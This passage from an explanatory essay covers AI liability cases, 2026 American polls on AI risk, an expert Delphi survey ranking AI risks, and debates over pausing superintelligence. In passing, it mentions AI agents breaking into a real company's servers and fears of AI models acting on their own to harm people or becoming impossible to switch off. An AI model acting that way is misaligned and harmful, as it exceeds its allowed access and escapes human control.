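The decided cases contradict the claim in its simple form. Air Canada, Google and Tesla lost, and Uber settled. Air Canada lost despite blaming the machine, and Tesla has so far failed to clear itself by blaming the driver. Delay is a more realistic complaint. Benavides died in 2019, and Tesla was still appealing more than seven years later. Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, which most people would not bother to do.

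These cases are weak evidence about superhuman machines because each involved a machine that did worse than a competent person would have. An airline clerk would have known the fare rules, and an attentive driver would have stopped for Herzberg. It is easier to find a company at fault when its machine was plainly not good enough.

The nursing-home robot is a harder case for the law. It injures a resident once in 10,000 lifts, while nurses would injure five. The manager was not negligent, because he chose the safer option. The robot may not be defective either, if no better design was available. Insurance may not help, since a liability policy pays only when the insured company is liable. One such policy, launched at Lloyd's of London in May 2025, covers businesses when somebody sues them over an underperforming AI product, according to PYMNTS.

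Vaccines raise a similar problem, because they prevent far more harm than they cause but still injure a few people through nobody's fault. Since 1988 the United States has compensated many of these people from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar fund could compensate people injured by the robot. If an average injury costs €50,000, a charge of €5 per lift would pay for all the injuries, and the old man with the broken hip would not have to prove that anyone had done wrong.

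## What the public and experts say they fear

How far governments go with rules like these depends partly on what voters want. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in autumn 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and shortly before the midterm elections. Majorities said they worried about losing control of AI and about depending on it, although the size of the majority varied widely with the question.

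### The autumn polls

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll conducted from 9 to 13 October, 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Ipsos questioned 2,545 people from a randomly sampled panel. The Pulse of NH's reprint gives a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for questions put to only half the sample.

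The poll also asked respondents to rate the risk of various consequences of AI. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, with 73% calling it a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs, with 65%. Three other answers relate more directly to the critics' charges or show a wider gap between the parties.

| Share seeing a high risk of | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
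| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The first of these is close to the charge of dependence, though it could describe both a person who asks a chatbot what to cook and a hospital that cannot read its own scans. "High" also seems to cover two answers, since iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the same poll, describes these people as seeing a "high or very high" risk. Far fewer people expected benefits, with 34% seeing a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier and 20% a big chance of it making people more productive.

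The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost nobody objects to human control in principle, so that figure is weak evidence of what people would give up to keep it.

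CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a 16–18 September poll of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

### How the question changes the answer

Respondents to the ABC poll had to choose between good and bad. Those in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, could also say they were not sure, and about half did so or gave no answer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one.

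When people had to choose, the negative share rose from 39% to 57%, and the positive share rose even more, from 11% to 42%. If the two samples held the same views, about 31 of every 50 undecided people would call AI good when pressed, and about 18 would call it bad. The polls were three weeks apart and worded differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people with settled views are mostly hostile to AI and that the rest lean mildly in its favour.

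Questions about slowing down also gave different results.

| Poll in 2026 | Choice offered | Slower or safer | Faster or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Pause development, or continue? | 48% | 31% |
| CNBC, 14–18 October, registered voters | Pause until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China? | 52% | 32% |
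| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the world? | 73% | 23% |

The last question got the largest majority, probably because respondents could choose safety without supporting a pause. The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and the CNBC figures from UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

Fear of extinction is especially hard to poll because answers such as "significant risk" have no number attached. In the Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports the combined total of 63% and warns that majority opinion is a poor guide to the real danger. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll.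 Most people who answer "almost certainly" presumably still make long-term plans, so their answer may not reflect what they actually expect.

### Whether the fear is growing

In May 2023, 61% of more than 4,400 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, and 22% disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk*. Someone who sees even a small risk could agree with that statement, so the poll cannot show whether fear of extinction has grown since.

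Other measures have worsened. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement. Opinion about the speed of AI development has changed less. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC had put the figure at 64% of adults in the autumn.

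Most of these rises began before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot be their main cause. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, negative views rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with samples of that size the difference could be due to chance.

### Age and party

Young adults are the most negative about AI in several polls, although they use it the most. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup also found that attitudes toward AI cooled most among young adults.

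The pattern is less consistent for jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. Two months later, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs, and suggested that familiarity with AI might explain the difference. If so, familiarity does not seem to make young people view AI more favourably overall.

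Since 2023, Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI's threat to humanity. In the May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters were worried about it, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. Part of the change may be because voters often take their views from their party's leaders, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Still, 54% of Republicans said in an ABC poll that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

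### Europe, Asia and robots

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of respondents in the United States and Italy said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

In a European Commission survey published in 2025, around 60% of people in the EU viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, but more than 80% thought AI there needed careful management. Together, these views resemble the American wish to slow AI down without stopping it.

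Attitudes to care robots seem to depend on what the robot does. In a 2017 EU survey, only about a quarter of people were comfortable with the idea of a robot providing services and companionship when they were old or infirm. In a 2013 Japanese government survey, about two-thirds said they would want care robots used if they needed care themselves. The difference may not be cultural, because the Japanese survey was mainly about machines that help with physical care, while the European one mentioned companionship. A person might well accept a robot that lifts her out of bed but refuse one that keeps her company. Both surveys predate chatbots that can hold a conversation.

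### Using what one fears

AI use has grown while opinion of it has worsened. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. In the ABC poll, 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% called it bad, but respondents rated it much worse for society.

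People can use AI and worry about its effects without being hypocrites. A driver can reasonably enjoy her car and dislike the traffic, because selling the car would greatly inconvenience her and barely reduce the traffic. Similarly, a worker who gives up her chatbot may fall behind her colleagues without slowing AI down. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", and using it because others expect it doesn't imply approval.

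People's optimism about their own lives may also explain some of the gap. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of people thought generative AI was very or extremely risky for society and 32% thought so for the average American, but only 23% thought so for themselves. Their estimates of the benefits hardly differed, at 22% for society, 19% for the average American and 21% for themselves. A large group of people cannot all be safer than average, so some are probably underestimating their own risk.

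People are more clearly wary of letting AI make decisions. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted AI kept out entirely. YouGov (2026) found that only 23% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% to make unbiased ones. Aziz Huq's argument for a well-calibrated machine decision therefore has little public support so far, even among people who use AI.

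Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac, commenting on the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), noted that people were more open to AI in policing and facial recognition than in decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare. She suggested that they may see policing as protecting society instead of judging individuals. But police use of facial recognition also affects individuals, since a faulty match can lead to an arrest.

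Few polls include a direct question about lost skills, but people raise the subject themselves. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* sorted answers voters gave in their own words into recurring themes. The decline of human skills and critical thinking came third, after economic worries and misinformation. Because voters raised it unprompted, this is better evidence of real concern than a high score on a pollster's list.

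### What 272 experts said

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

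The experts considered the harm that 24 risks could cause over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they take sensible, affordable precautions. Every expert could also name three top concerns from the whole list.

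Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% with precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far less than extinction. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, that would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing.

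Loss of human agency, one of the 24 risks, covered people who hand key decisions to AI, feel disempowered, become mentally enfeebled or can no longer shape their own lives. It was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common top concerns. The fifth most common concern was chosen by 21.6% of experts, so at most about one in five chose loss of agency. With precautions, the average estimated chance of catastrophe from it was between 5% and 10%.

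The scale may partly explain this ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture the deaths and financial losses from a sudden attack than those from a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the top concerns, so the experts were apparently more worried about it than their severity scores suggested. One expert who chose loss of agency expected it to be neglected, and feared that people would come to depend on millions of AI agents so heavily that they could not "just turn it off". This is the argument that institutions can become too dependent on their machines to stop them.

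The experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them, typically rating both groups 4 or 5 out of 5. They typically rated members of the public affected by AI 2 or 3, though they considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable. In written comments, some experts disagreed about who was primarily responsible for loss of agency. One said it was users, and therefore recommended teaching people to use AI critically. Another said it was developers, because their designs determine how much autonomy users keep.

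"Responsible" here combines the duty to deal with a risk, the ability to do so and a role in causing it. The study therefore addresses who should act, but not whether Matthias is right that nobody may deserve blame afterwards. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up belonging to none of them. They also note that developers have a commercial reason to avoid costly precautions and to press governments for weaker rules.

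The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, so their probabilities may reflect more worry than other experts feel. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Because 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, the study provides little evidence about expert opinion in Asia.

### What organised critics ask for

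The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Judging by the autumn polls, public support is far from strong enough to meet that condition. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

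Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for something milder that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need agreement from competitors, who gain by refusing while everyone else slows down.

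A ban and a slower pace also rest on different views of the control problem. If nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence correctable, slowing down only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to learn how. Supporters of a slower pace are counting on them to do so. A ban doesn't depend on researchers succeeding, but enforcing it requires a precise definition of superintelligence.

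### The charge that the alarm is marketing

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the debate over superintelligence helps AI companies. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that "AI" is largely a marketing label for a mixture of technologies. In their view, people who promise superintelligence and people who dread it both exaggerate what the machines can do. Warnings that a product might overpower humanity also make it seem impressive, while the companies face less scrutiny over surveillance, biased decisions, poorly paid data work and the use of artists' work without permission.

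Much of the public shares the suspicion about motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said to replace human workers. The harm done by Robodebt also supports Bender and Hanna, because it required only simple arithmetic, a division by 26.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether fear of future catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The immediate harms worried them more in any case. The ABC poll fits this result, since hacking and job losses ranked far above extinction. However,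 these findings are about public opinion, and existential risk might still distract politicians or research funders with limited time and money from immediate harms.

A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and many other critics have nothing to sell. Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them, and California is now citing OpenAI's own in court. Bender and Hanna's doubts about what the machines can do have become harder to sustain since AI agents broke into a real company's servers, but their doubts about who benefits from the alarm could be right even if the machines are capable.

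### The argument about China

Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage, and he rejected Sanders's proposal, arguing that America should lead the race. His spokeswoman Liz Huston told reporters that he was determined to keep the country ahead in superintelligence while protecting American consumers. In the CNBC poll, about 55% of MAGA supporters, his strongest backers, wanted companies to continue while Congress prepares rules, and 27% wanted a pause.

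The argument for competing with China persuades fewer people elsewhere. The CNBC question gave the Chinese threat as the reason to continue, yet a majority of voters still preferred a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of human control. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she couldn't see why America had to do something just because China was doing it.

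Her reply has moral force, but it doesn't address the strategic point. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and pause for six while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead falls to three months, which may be acceptable. If they had started only four months ahead, the same pause would leave them two months behind. Whether one country should pause therefore depends on the size of its lead, which outsiders can only estimate, and on how it uses the pause.

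Also, if the critics are right, a country that wins the race by skipping precautions may be the first to lose control of what it has built, which would make winning worth less. Saeri and colleagues conclude that risks such as cyberattacks and competition between developers may require international coordination, because they cross borders and most laws apply only within one country. An agreement to slow down together would preserve any existing lead, provided each side could check that the other was complying.
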